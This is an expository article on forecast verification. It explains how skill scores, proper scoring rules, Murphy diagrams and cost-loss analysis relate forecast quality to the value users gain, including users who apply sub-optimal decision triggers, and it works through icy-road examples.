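# Forecast skill and its value to decision-makers who use forecasts sub-optimally

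## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Forecast verification means comparing forecasts with what later happened. Meteorologists, hydrologists and economists often report the result as a skill score, which measures how much a forecast improved on a simple alternative such as the long-run average. But a farmer who receives a frost forecast wants to lose fewer plants and spend less on protecting them, and whether a better skill score leads to that depends on what the farmer does with the forecast.

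Pinson (2013), a review in *Wind Energy*, considers a wind producer on Nord Pool, the Scandinavian power exchange. The producer has to promise an amount of energy for every hour of the next day, twelve hours before delivery begins, and pays for any deviation. Pinson worked out which forecasts would serve a producer who maximises expected revenue. The review ends by acknowledging that it was not clear how forecasts with better skill scores or calibration would bring added value to decision-makers, "especially when they might use these forecasts sub-optimally". Pinson called for decision-theoretic work to link forecasters' skill scores to users' utility, and for simulation studies that feed forecasts of varying quality into a wide range of operational problems. The concern was practical. Many power system operators prefer a single number to a distribution because they find it easier to handle,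 even where the best decision needs the distribution.

### Quality and value

The terms quality and value come from *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993), an essay on why forecasters and users disagree about which weather forecasts are good. Murphy separated them from a third property, consistency, which is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. Quality is the match between forecasts and observations. Value is the benefit, economic or other, that decision-makers gain from using the forecasts.

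Outsiders can rarely check consistency because they have no access to the forecaster's judgement (Brooks and Doswell, 1996), but it still affects the other two. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 40% chance but announces 70% to be on the safe side changes both the forecast's score and the actions of the people who trust it.

A forecast can have high quality but little value, or the reverse. The Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research (CAWCR) gives an example of each in its guide to verification. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is nearly always right, but hardly anyone needs it. A model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but at the wrong spots does badly on most standard measures, yet it can still help a forecaster write the public forecast. Murphy reported that studies had found the relation between quality and value to be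 nonlinear, and possibly not even monotonic if one ignores that quality has several aspects. In that case, a forecast could improve on a single measure of quality and become less useful.

The distinction has since spread to other fields, though forecasters don't always apply it. Three decades after Murphy's essay, the review *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) notes that critics still object to the exclusive use of statistical error measures.

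Newer forecasting methods have not removed the problem either. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared a conventional European ensemble forecast (many runs of a weather model from slightly different starting points) with a machine-learning model on simulated decisions about frost protection. Fifteen days ahead, the two did about equally well on standard measures of temperature forecasts. Yet a user who chose the machine-learning model would have paid up to 15% less if the crop was hardy, and up to 11% more if mild cold could damage it. The study checked each model against a different reconstruction of the actual weather, which may explain some of the difference. Its simulated users always acted optimally, so it does not address Pinson's harder case.

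*When better traffic forecasts fail to improve signal control* (2026) reports that, with demand data from Xuancheng in China, better traffic forecasts brought no stable reduction in queues at signals. Exact knowledge of the coming traffic events did not shorten the queues either, although in a constructed test case knowledge of the future reduced the quantity the controller minimizes by 61.5%. Something other than forecast accuracy was therefore the obstacle on the real test days, and the paper points to factors such as how well the controller's objective matches the result that people want.

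### Decisions, rules and forms of forecast

A decision problem, as Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, sets it out, has a set of possible outcomes *y*, a set of possible actions *a*, and a loss for every combination of the two. One can equally well work with utilities *u*(*a*, *y*), where a utility is a loss with its sign reversed. The user is the decision-maker who receives the forecast. Given a forecast distribution *F*, the optimal action is the one with the highest expected utility if *F* is true:

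*a*\*(*F*) = the action *a* that maximises E[*u*(*a*, *Y*)], where *Y* has the distribution *F*.

Statisticians call it the Bayes act, and economists the best response.

A user need not take the optimal action. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) uses a wider notion, the decision rule, which is any map from a predicted probability to an action. "Take an umbrella if the chance of rain is above one half" is a decision rule, regardless of how heavy the umbrella is or how much its owner minds getting wet. Always ignoring the forecast is also a decision rule. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, similarly distinguish prescriptive models, which specify how a user should respond, from descriptive models of how users do respond. The *Relative Economic Value Score* page in the documentation for scores, a verification software package, lists some reasons why the two differ, including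 loss aversion, the influence of recent and memorable events, and organisational inertia.

Forecasts come in four forms. A point forecast is a single number, such as the expected output of a wind farm between noon and one o'clock tomorrow. A quantile is the value that the outcome has a stated probability, say 90%, of falling below. A marginal density is the whole distribution of one quantity at one time and place, but it doesn't show how that quantity varies with others. Trajectories, which operations researchers call scenarios, are sampled joint paths over several times, places or variables, so they include the dependence that marginal densities omit. The form a user needs depends on the decision. For an event that either happens or does not, one probability gives the whole distribution, so these events are the easiest place to begin.

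### The cost-loss problem

The simplest decision of this kind is the cost-loss problem. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces it to a 1922 paper by Ångström. The user faces an adverse event, such as ice on a road. Protection costs *C* whether or not the event occurs. Without protection, the user loses *L* if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. Suppose *C* is 15 and *L* is 100, in any currency, and the event occurs on 30% of days.

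| | Event occurs | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | 15 | 15 |
| Do not protect | 100 | 0 |

Protecting costs 15 whether or not the event occurs, while not protecting costs 100*p* on average, where *p* is the probability of the event. Protecting is therefore optimal when *p* exceeds 15/100, or 0.15. This threshold, *C*/*L*, is the cost-loss ratio. A user's trigger is the forecast probability at which they actually start to protect, and it can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

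Few cost-loss ratios have been published. Richardson lists 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for the fuel that aircraft carry and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. The ratio of 0.15 in the example is slightly above all of these. According to the documentation of scores, real cost data hardly exist, in many cases because they are commercially or politically sensitive.

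Without a forecast, a user who knows only that the event occurs on 30% of days must choose the same action every day. Always protecting costs 15 a day and never protecting costs an average of 30, so the best fixed action is to protect. Forecast value is the saving relative to the best fixed action, here 15 minus the user's average daily cost when following the forecast. With perfect forecasts, the user would protect on 30% of days and pay an average of 4.5 a day, so forecast value cannot exceed 10.5. Relative value is forecast value divided by that maximum. Both can be negative, since a user with a bad enough rule may pay more than the 15 a day that always protecting costs.

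Richardson shows that the analysis also holds when protection is only partial. If ice still did damage of 20 on a gritted road, protecting would cost 15 + 20*p* on average, and the threshold would rise to 15/80, or about 0.19. The analysis also covers users who care about more than their average expense. A risk-averse user, who minds a loss of 100 more than its average cost would warrant, will protect at probabilities below 0.15, and this is the right choice given that user's utility. A trigger of 0.10 therefore does not prove that someone uses a forecast badly. A trigger of 0.40 is harder to justify, because risk aversion lowers the threshold. In the worked example, utility is minus the cost.

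### Calibration and skill

A forecast is calibrated if events occur as often as the forecast probabilities imply. For example, the event should occur on 20% of the days with a forecast of 0.2. Meteorologists also call this reliability.

A user can take a forecast at face value only if it is calibrated. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) distinguishes two rules for a choice such as whether to cancel a flight. The best rule compares the user's threshold with the actual probability of the event given the forecast. In practice users do not know that probability, so the second rule uses the forecast instead. Suppose that a forecaster gives a probability of 0.10 on days when the event occurs 30% of the time. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.15 who trusts the forecast will leave the road unprotected, at an average cost of 30% of the potential loss, when protection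 would have cost 15%. That choice is optimal if the forecast is correct, but a user who knew the forecaster's track record would protect the road. Sub-optimal use means following a decision rule that does not pick the action with the highest expected utility given the forecast *and* its track record. When the forecast is calibrated, taking it at face value leads to the same action as accounting for its track record, so any remaining fault is in the user's rule.

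Calibration is easy to achieve if one does not mind being useless. A forecaster who gives 0.3 every day is perfectly calibrated in the example and adds nothing to what the user already knew. To reward information as well, forecasters use scoring rules, which turn a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. For the probability of an event the usual choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability *q* and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. If the event has true probability *p*, the expected penalty is

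*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the forecaster does best by reporting the true probability. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. For a calibrated forecast, only *p*(1 − *p*) remains. This term is small when the forecaster can give probabilities near 0 or 1, and largest when the probability is one half.

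A skill score sets the average penalty *S* of a forecast against the average penalty *S*ref of a reference forecast:

skill score = 1 − *S*/*S*ref.

A skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one as good as the reference forecast, and negative for a worse one. The reference is usually either the event's long-run frequency or persistence, which is the forecast that nothing will change. CAWCR explains that the comparison is meant to avoid crediting a forecaster for weather that was easy to predict.

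The same forecasts can score very differently on different measures of skill. Richardson compares two measures for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' ensemble forecasts of an unusually large upper-air pressure anomaly in spring 2002. One measured how well the probabilities separated occasions with the event from occasions without it, and it stayed above 40% for all ten forecast days, but the Brier skill score showed no skill beyond day 8.

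### Two forecasts for the same road

Two forecasters now offer their services to the user with the icy road. Forecast A gives a probability of 0.1 on half the days and 0.5 on the other half. Forecast B gives 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, each on a quarter of days. Over 1,000 typical days the record looks like this:

| Forecast | Probability given | Days | Days with the event | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
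| A | 0.1 | 500 | 50 | 0.09 |
| A | 0.5 | 500 | 250 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 250 | 50 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.3 | 250 | 75 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.7 | 250 | 175 | 0.21 |

Both forecasts are calibrated. A's Brier score is the average of 0.09 and 0.25, which is 0.170, and B's is the average over its four groups, which is 0.145. Someone who always forecast 0.3 would score 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.210. With that as the reference, the skill score is 1 − 0.170/0.210, or 0.19, for A and 1 − 0.145/0.210, or 0.31, for B.

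B's 0 and 0.2 average to A's 0.1, and B's 0.3 and 0.7 average to A's 0.5, so B could be the work of a forecaster who has all of A's information and more.

A user who protects whenever the probability exceeds 0.15 takes the optimal action with either forecast. Suppose a neighbour with the same costs and weather protects only when the probability is at least 0.4. The neighbour protects on half the days with A, but on only a quarter with B. Is every user better off with B?

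## What a skill score implies for a user who acts optimally

With forecast A, the user whose protection costs 15 leaves the road unprotected on days with a probability of 0.1, at an average loss of 10, and pays 15 to protect it on the rest. The average daily expense is 12.50. With forecast B, the user leaves the road unprotected only when the probability is 0, so the expense is zero on a quarter of days and 15 on the others, an average of 11.25. Always protecting would cost 15 a day, and perfect foresight would reduce the average to 4.50. Forecast B, which has the higher skill score, is therefore also worth more to this user.

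No user of this road who acts optimally is worse off with B than with A, whatever protection costs. This result depends on how B's information relates to A's. B's better Brier score alone guarantees only an advantage averaged over many users.

### Every decision problem defines a score

Suppose a user takes the optimal action *a*\*(*F*) for whatever forecast *F* arrives, and let the forecaster's penalty be the user's utility with its sign reversed:

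*S*(*F*, *y*) = −*u*(*a*\*(*F*), *y*).

This penalty is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true distribution of outcomes. If that distribution is *G*, a forecast of *G* leads the user to the action with the highest expected utility under *G*. Any other forecast leads to the same action or to one that does no better. The argument holds for any number of possible actions, and the utilities need not be monetary.

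The rule need not be strictly proper. The user with the icy road protects whether the forecast is 0.2 or 0.7, so a forecaster who says 0.2 when the true probability is 0.7 gets the same score as one who says 0.7.

Conversely, every proper scoring rule corresponds to a decision problem. Given such a rule, one can construct a user whose possible actions are the forecasts themselves and whose utility is the negative of the penalty. Because the rule is proper, this user does best by choosing the forecast they were given. Foster and Hart (2026) give a short proof of both directions in *Proper Calibeating* and trace the equivalence to Leonard Savage's 1971 work. However, the decision problem that corresponds to a score may be one that nobody faces. Raeth and Ludwig make this point about a common score for whole distributions, noting that anyone who verifies forecasts with it assumes that its implicit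 cost structure suits the task.

A user who takes miscalibrated forecasts at face value loses utility. Foster and Hart split the average penalty under any proper scoring rule into a calibration part and a part that depends only on how the forecasts sort the cases. When the rule is derived from the user's utilities, the calibration part is exactly the user's regret. Regret is the extra utility the user would have gained from the best possible translation of forecasts into actions, chosen with hindsight.

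A measure that is not proper does not correspond to the results of any user who acts optimally. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, simulated events with probabilities between 0 and 0.5. One forecaster reported the true probabilities, another halved them and a third doubled them. The critical success index divides the hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, and some meteorologists rank forecasts by its highest value over all probability thresholds. That value was 0.214 for all three forecasters, but their Brier scores were 0.100, 0.106 and 0.125 respectively. The highest value of the index measures how well a forecast ranks cases by likelihood but not whether its probabilities are right, which matters a great deal to someone who acts on them directly.

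### The Brier score as an average over users

For an event that either happens or does not, one can break the decision problem behind a score into cost-loss problems. Measure money in units of the potential loss, so that protection costs θ, the user's cost-loss ratio, and an unprotected event costs 1. The user protects when the forecast probability *q* exceeds θ. Compared with someone who has perfect foresight, this user pays the following excess, *e*(θ; *q*, *y*):

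| | Event occurs (*y* = 1) | No event (*y* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Protect (*q* > θ) | 0 | θ |
| Do not protect (*q* ≤ θ) | 1 − θ | 0 |

The θ in the right-hand column is the cost of needless protection. The 1 − θ is the loss from an unprotected event minus the cost of protection. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) calls such functions elementary scores.

The Brier score is twice the average excess expense of optimal users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose these users all receive the same forecast *q*. If the event does not occur, those with ratios below *q* have protected unnecessarily, and their excess is the integral of θ from 0 to *q*, which is *q*²/2. If the event does occur, those with ratios of *q* or more have suffered the loss, and their excess is the integral of 1 − θ from *q* to 1, which is (1 − *q*)²/2. These amounts are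 half the corresponding Brier penalties, *q*² and (1 − *q*)².

Other proper scores use other weights. Savage showed that, apart from technical exceptions, a proper scoring rule for an event has the form

*S*(*q*, *y*) = φ(*y*) − φ(*q*) − φ′(*q*)(*y* − *q*),

where φ is a convex function. If *y* = 0, the derivative of this expression with respect to *q* is *q*φ″(*q*), and the penalty is zero at *q* = 0. The penalty is therefore the integral of θφ″(θ) from 0 to *q*. The same steps for *y* = 1 give the integral of (1 − θ)φ″(θ) from *q* to 1. Together,

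*S*(*q*, *y*) = ∫ *w*(θ) *e*(θ; *q*, *y*) dθ, for θ from 0 to 1, with *w*(θ) = φ″(θ).

Every proper score is a weighted total of the excess expenses at different cost-loss ratios, and any set of non-negative weights gives a proper score. Shuford, Albert and Massengill published a version of this result in 1966, and Schervish gave a more general one in 1989. If φ has kinks, some of the weight is concentrated at single ratios.

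For the Brier score, φ(*t*) is *t*², so the weight is 2 at every ratio. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Its weight is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is 4 at a ratio of one half and 101 at a ratio of 0.01. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) describes this weighting as spreading users evenly over the log-odds of the ratio, which favours rare decisions with serious consequences. The misclassification rate, a common measure in machine learning, puts all its weight on users for whom protection costs exactly half the loss.

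The choice of weights can reverse a ranking of forecasters. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, compared daily forecasts of solar flares from 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's Brier score was 0.184, slightly better than Trinity College Dublin's 0.193. Under the logarithmic score, Dublin scored 0.587, while the Korean agency received an infinite penalty because it had at least once given zero probability to an outcome that occurred.

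In the analysis above, θ sets both the user's costs and the probability at which the user acts. Dimitriadis and colleagues mention a more general loss that separates the two. That loss is needed to describe the neighbour who has a cost-loss ratio of 0.15 but protects only when the forecast probability reaches 0.4. No proper score is an average over the losses of such users.

### Quantiles and whole distributions

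The same reasoning applies to quantities such as the level of a river. Suppose a cellar floods when the river rises above a height *z*. An owner with cost-loss ratio θ should protect the cellar if the probability of a level above *z* exceeds θ, or equivalently, if the 1 − θ quantile of the forecast lies above *z*. An owner with a ratio of 0.1 therefore needs only the 90% quantile from the forecaster.

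Suppose there is a house at every centimetre of height along the bank, and all the owners have a ratio of 0.1. If the forecast quantile *x* turns out higher than the river's actual level *y*, the owners between the two have protected for nothing, at 0.1 each. If it turns out lower, the owners in between have a flooded cellar, and each pays an excess of 0.9. The total penalty is

0.1(*x* − *y*) if *x* is above *y*, and 0.9(*y* − *x*) if *x* is below *y*.

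This is the quantile score, or pinball loss, the usual penalty for a quantile forecast. Ehm and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every scoring rule that rewards an honest quantile forecast is a weighted total of this kind over heights. The weights could, for example, be larger at the heights where most of the houses stand. Scoring rules for the mean have a similar representation, in which investors decide whether to pay a fixed price for an uncertain return. Squared error weights all the prices equally.

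Adding up over cost-loss ratios as well as heights gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the most widely used score for a forecast distribution of a single quantity. If *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability of a level no higher than *z*, the CRPS is the integral over all *z* of the squared difference between *F*(*z*) and the outcome, which is 1 if the level was no higher than *z* and 0 otherwise. For each height the squared difference is a Brier score, which is twice an average over cost-loss ratios. The CRPS therefore gives equal weight to every centimetre of river level and, within each centimetre, to every cost-loss ratio.

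The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses a skill score based on the CRPS for several of its headline measures, according to its *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*. The CRPS weights every centimetre of river height equally, but some heights affect the average score much more than others. On most days the forecast gives almost no chance of a flood and none occurs, so the heights at which cellars flood add almost nothing to the score. A new forecasting system could therefore improve its CRPS entirely through better forecasts of ordinary levels, with no benefit to cellar owners.

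This way of breaking down scores has limits. Ehm and colleagues conclude that forecasts for three or more categories do not appear to have a comparably simple family of elementary scores, and scores for trajectories raise other problems. The general equivalence between proper scores and decision problems still holds in both cases.

### Murphy diagrams

When nobody knows the right weights, one can plot the excess expense for every cost-loss ratio and leave the weighting to the reader. Ehm and colleagues call this plot a Murphy diagram, after Allan Murphy, who drew similar diagrams in 1977. For a set of probability forecasts, the curve shows the excess expense *e*, averaged over all the forecasts and their outcomes, at each ratio θ between 0 and 1. When two sets of forecasts are compared, the one with the lower curve at a given ratio is better for users with that ratio. The area under a curve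 is half the Brier score. Dimitriadis and colleagues double the elementary score, which makes the area equal to the Brier score.

For the icy road, with a potential loss of 100, the optimal user's average daily expense is as follows.

| Cost of protection | Best fixed action | Forecast A | Forecast B | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.75 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 7.50 | 3 |
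| 15 | 15 | 12.50 | 11.25 | 4.50 |
| 25 | 25 | 17.50 | 17.50 | 7.50 |
| 40 | 30 | 25 | 22.50 | 12 |
| 50 | 30 | 30 | 25 | 15 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 27.50 | 18 |
| 80 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 24 |

The height of a Murphy curve is the forecast's expense minus the last column, divided by 100. At a ratio of 0.15, the height is 0.080 for A and 0.0675 for B. B's curve is below A's for ratios between 0 and 0.2 and between 0.3 and 0.7, and the two coincide everywhere else. The area between them is 0.0125, half the difference between A's Brier score of 0.170 and B's of 0.145.

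Ehm and colleagues drew the diagram for forecasts of US recessions over 186 quarters up to mid-2014. They compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a panel run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, with a statistical model based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. For the current quarter, the survey had the lower curve at every ratio. The 95% confidence band for the difference excluded zero at low ratios, so the evidence is firmest for users who would act on a small risk of recession. The survey did better partly because its panel had seen economic news from within the quarter, which the model lacked.

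Such a clear result is unusual for two forecasts of similar quality. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), which deals with insurance premiums, advises against expecting one of two similarly accurate pricing rules to perform better at every threshold, and warns that noise in the outcomes also disturbs the curves.

The curves crossed when Loveday and colleagues compared an automated thunderstorm forecast with the version that Australian Bureau of Meteorology meteorologists edit for the public. The comparison covered the tropical waters north of Australia in the summer of 2022–23. For the first forecast day, the editing helped or did no harm at most thresholds, but it made the forecast worse for users who act at probabilities between about 22% and 29%. The meteorologists had regularly capped the probability just below 30% to keep it consistent with a separate outlook. The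 edited forecast had the better Brier score, but the automated one was marginally better on a score that puts weight only on 9.5% and 29.5%, the boundaries between the Bureau's outlook categories.

### When one forecast is better for every optimal user

If one forecast's Murphy curve is nowhere above another's, the first forecast does at least as well under every proper score, because each score is a weighted total of the curve's heights. Every decision problem defines a proper score, so the first forecast is also at least as good for every user who takes it at face value and acts optimally, even a user with dozens of possible actions. Statisticians say that the first forecast dominates the second.

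B dominates A because a user who receives B can treat 0 and 0.2 as the same forecast, and 0.3 and 0.7 as the same forecast, and so copy whatever a user of A would do. Acting optimally on B therefore cannot be worse than acting on A. The same argument applies to any refinement, meaning a calibrated forecast that splits the cases of a coarser calibrated forecast into more groups.

The statistician David Blackwell's notion of sufficiency covers more cases. One forecast is sufficient for another if someone who sees only the first could generate the second without knowing the outcome, using random numbers if necessary. For example, if a forecaster randomly scrambles some of B's probabilities, B is sufficient for the resulting forecast. The copying argument still works because the user of B can apply the same random scrambling.

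*Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) discusses a graphical test for calibrated forecasts that uses the Lorenz curve, which is better known from studies of income inequality. With days sorted from the lowest forecast probability to the highest, the curve shows the cumulative share of the total probability. If the curves of two calibrated forecasts do not cross, the forecast with the more unequal probabilities dominates. On the icy road, the lower half of days accounts for 17% of the total with either forecast. The lowest three quarters account for 58% with A and 42% with B, and B's curve is never above A's.

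A forecaster with more information does not always serve users better. Ehm and colleagues cite two results on when one forecaster dominates another. Holzmann and Eulert proved in 2014 that if two forecasters both make ideal use of what they know, and one knows everything the other does, the better-informed one dominates. Tsyplakov showed in the same year that an ideal forecaster also dominates anyone who makes poor use of the same information. Neither result covers a forecaster who has more information but uses it badly. As Ehm and colleagues acknowledge, real forecasts are hardly ever ideal, and one forecaster's information need not include the other's.

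Two forecasts can suit different users even if both are calibrated. Suppose, as in an example from Dimitriadis and colleagues, that the true probability of an event is equally likely each day to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One forecaster knows the exact probability when it is below 1/4 or above 3/4, and otherwise says 1/2. A second forecaster knows the exact probability when it is between 1/4 and 3/4, and says 1/8 when it is lower and 7/8 when it is higher. The second forecaster has the lower Brier score, 0.169 against 0.177, and therefore more skill.

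A user who faces a loss of 100 and can protect against it for 10 gains nothing from the second forecaster. That forecaster never gives a probability below 1/8, so the user protects every day and pays 10, as they would with no forecast. With the first forecaster, the user can skip protection on the safest tenth of days, which lowers the average daily expense to 9.50. Both forecasters are calibrated and the user acts optimally on each forecast, yet the second forecaster, who has the higher skill score, is worth less to this user. Murphy's warning that value may fall as a single measure of quality rises therefore applies even to users who act optimally.

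### Relative value and the users who exist

Richardson uses relative value to compare the benefit to different users. If *o* is the frequency of the event, the best fixed action costs *E*fixed = min(*C*, *oL*), perfect foresight costs *E*perfect = *oC*, and the formula is

*V* = (*E*fixed − *E*forecast) / (*E*fixed − *E*perfect).

For the user whose protection costs 15, this gives 2.50/10.50, or 0.24, for A and 3.75/10.50, or 0.36, for B. One can also write *V* in terms of the hit rate *h*, which is the share of events for which the user had protected, and the false alarm rate *f*, the share of non-events for which the user had protected:

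*V* = [min(θ, *o*) − *f*(1 − *o*)θ + *ho*(1 − θ) − *o*] / [min(θ, *o*) − *o*θ].

The formula contains two separate measures of quality, *h* and *f*, as well as the user's ratio, so a single skill score cannot determine the value for every user. *V* peaks for users whose ratio equals the frequency of the event, where it equals *h* − *f*, which meteorologists call the Peirce skill score. On the icy road, the peak is at a protection cost of 30, and it is 0.48 for both forecasts. A and B are therefore equally good by peak value, although B has the higher Brier skill score.

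Wilks (2001), in *A skill score based on economic value for probability forecasts*, proposed showing relative value as a curve over the full range of cost-loss ratios. Published curves often assume that each user acts on the trigger that works best for the same data used to plot the curve. CAWCR's *Cost/loss model and the relative value* calls the resulting value "potential value". In practice, users have to choose a trigger from past forecasts, so their actual value may be lower if conditions change or the record is short.

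If users are spread evenly over the cost-loss ratios and have equal potential losses, the Brier skill score also equals their overall relative value, which is their total saving divided by the total saving possible. Real users are probably not spread evenly, since the few published ratios are nearly all below 0.13. Richardson examined forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, an event that occurred on about 2% of occasions. Five days ahead, the Brier skill score was only 0.06, but the relative value reached about 0.6 for users with low ratios.

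The assumed mix of users can affect how a forecasting centre should spend its computing budget. In Richardson's idealised calculations, the Brier skill score hardly improved beyond 30 to 50 ensemble members. But for an event with a frequency of 1% and users concentrated at low cost-loss ratios, increasing the ensemble to several hundred members could still bring benefits.

Replacing the weights *w*(θ) with the total potential loss of the users at each ratio gives a score for a particular group of users. The resulting score is still proper, so forecasters have no reason to misstate their probabilities. If the users on the icy road have ratios spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, a range that covers most of the published figures, A has a skill score of zero and B scores 0.36. A scores zero because its lowest probability is 0.1, so these users protect every day whatever A forecasts. If the ratios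 instead lie between 0.2 and 0.3, both score 0.43.

In *User decisions, and how these could guide developments in probabilistic forecasting*, Rodwell, Hammond and colleagues (2020) derived weights from the choices of visitors to a public event. They asked the visitors to decide about a trip to the beach, and used the probability at which each person would go to approximate that person's cost-loss ratio. They then used these ratios to calculate a User Brier Score. For ECMWF forecasts from 1995 to 2018, this score tended to be worse than the ordinary Brier score, largely because few visitors had high ratios.

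That method relies on the visitors acting optimally. *User-oriented forecast system development* (Rodwell, Hammond and colleagues, 2021) states that a person's threshold reveals their cost-loss ratio, and their overall expense is a proper score, if their action optimises their expected financial or emotional state. If some of the visitors had picked a poor threshold, the User Brier Score would still be proper, but its weights would not match the visitors' real costs.

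Even with the right weights, a score is an average over users, and any one of them may gain nothing from higher skill. If protecting the icy road costs 25, a user of A leaves it unprotected on half the days, at an average loss of 10, and pays 25 on the other half, for an average expense of 17.50. With B, the average expenses on the four groups of days are 0, 20, 25 and 25, which also average 17.50. B's extra information never changes what this user does, because it divides A's forecast of 0.1 into 0 and 0.2, both below the user's threshold of 0.25, and A's forecast of 0.5 into 0.3 and 0.7, both above it.

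## Calculating the value of a forecast that is used sub-optimally

Suppose a user in the icy road example protects only when the forecast probability is 0.5 or higher, although protection still costs 15 and the potential loss is 100. With forecast A, this user protects only on the days with a forecast of 0.5, as an optimal user would, and pays an average of 12.50 a day. With forecast B, the user protects only on the days with a forecast of 0.7, so the four groups of days cost 0, 20, 30 and 15, an average of 16.25.

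B has the higher skill score, and no user who acts optimally is worse off with it, but this user pays 3.75 a day more with B than with A. Ignoring B and protecting every day would cost only 15. The neighbour with a trigger of 0.4 pays the same amounts as this user, because neither forecaster ever gives a probability of 0.4 or slightly more.

### From a decision rule to a score

To calculate the value of a forecast under any decision rule, first write down the action *r*(*q*) that the user takes after each possible forecast *q*. Then insert that action in the loss:

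*S*(*q*, *y*) = loss(*r*(*q*), *y*).

Finally, average *S* over the forecasts and outcomes, either from a record or from assumed probabilities. In the cost-loss problem the average is

expense = *C* × (share of days with protection) + *L* × (share of days with an unprotected event).

With B and a trigger of 0.5, the user protects on 25% of days and has an unprotected event on 12.5% of days, so the expense is 15 × 0.25 + 100 × 0.125 = 16.25. The forecast value is 15 − 16.25 = −1.25, and the relative value is −0.12, compared with 0.24 for A.

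Studies of forecast value usually assume a rule for how decision-makers act on forecasts. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026), for example, compares the expense of a decision-maker who acts on a model's prediction with the expense of one who relies on historical data. The same calculation works with a sub-optimal rule if the rule is known. Rodwell and colleagues tried to find out people's rules by asking what would trigger them to act.

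The user's decision rule induces a scoring rule, *S*. *S* is proper exactly when the user always picks the best of the actions that the decision rule can produce, because a forecaster can influence the penalty only through the user's action. If the true distribution is *G*, an honest forecast leads to the action *r*(*G*), and false forecasts can lead to any of the other actions. Honesty therefore minimises the expected penalty if and only if none of those actions has a lower expected loss under *G* than *r*(*G*). *S* is proper if this holds for every *G*.

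A user with a poor repertoire of actions can therefore still reward honest forecasts. Suppose a warning sign costs 4 and reduces the potential loss on the road from 100 to 60. The sign is the best option when the probability of ice is between 0.10 and about 0.18. A user who never thinks of the sign, and protects when the probability is above 0.15, pays up to 2 too much on each such day. The user still chooses correctly between protecting and doing nothing, so the induced score is proper.

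With a trigger of 0.5, however, if the true probability is 0.3, an honest forecast leaves the road unprotected at an average cost of 30, while a forecast of 0.5 would reduce the cost to 15. A forecaster paid according to this user's expense would therefore exaggerate. Some rules for operating batteries reward biased forecasts in a similar way.

*Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) gives a general method for making an improper score proper. It replaces the forecast in the penalty with a report that would minimise the expected penalty if the forecast were true, and it works whenever such a report exists. Applied to a user's losses, however, the method replaces the user's action with the optimal one, so the new score measures the losses of a better decision-maker instead of the user's own.

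### The expense of a wrong trigger

If the forecast is calibrated, the harm from a wrong trigger has a simple form. Let *p* be the forecast probability, θ the cost-loss ratio and *t* the trigger. On days when *p* is above both θ and *t*, or below both, the user does the right thing. If *t* is too high and *p* lies between the two, the user accepts an average loss of *pL* when protection would have cost θ*L*, and so overpays by (*p* − θ)*L*. If *t* is too low, the user pays θ*L* to avoid an average loss of only *pL*, and overpays by (θ − *p*)*L*. Averaged over all days,

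extra expense = *L* × E[ |*p* − θ| × 1(*p* lies between θ and *t*) ],

where 1(…) is 1 on days that meet the condition and 0 on all others. If protection is only partial, *L* stands for the loss that it averts.

With A, no forecast lies above the ratio of 0.15 but below the trigger of 0.5, so the extra expense is zero. With B, the forecasts of 0.2 and 0.3 lie in this range, and each occurs on a quarter of days. They exceed the ratio by 0.05 and 0.15, so the extra expense is 100 × (0.05 + 0.15)/4, or 5. This is the difference between the 16.25 that the user pays and the 11.25 that an optimal user of B would pay.

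The extra expense depends on how many forecasts lie between the ratio and the trigger, and this number does not always fall as skill rises. A perfect forecast gives only probabilities of 0 and 1, so any trigger above 0 works equally well. A forecast that is always 0.3 has no skill and leaves the user with the 0.5 trigger unprotected every day. In order of increasing skill, this user's average expense is 30 with the constant forecast, 12.50 with A, 16.25 with B and 4.50 with a perfect forecast.

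A small error in the trigger often adds little expense. If the forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula gives an extra expense of *L*(*t* − θ)²/2. With a ratio θ of 0.15 and a loss *L* of 100, a trigger of 0.20 adds 0.125 a day and a trigger of 0.50 adds about 6.1. The second error is seven times as large as the first and adds 49 times as much expense. A small error can add more if many forecasts cluster just beyond the ratio.

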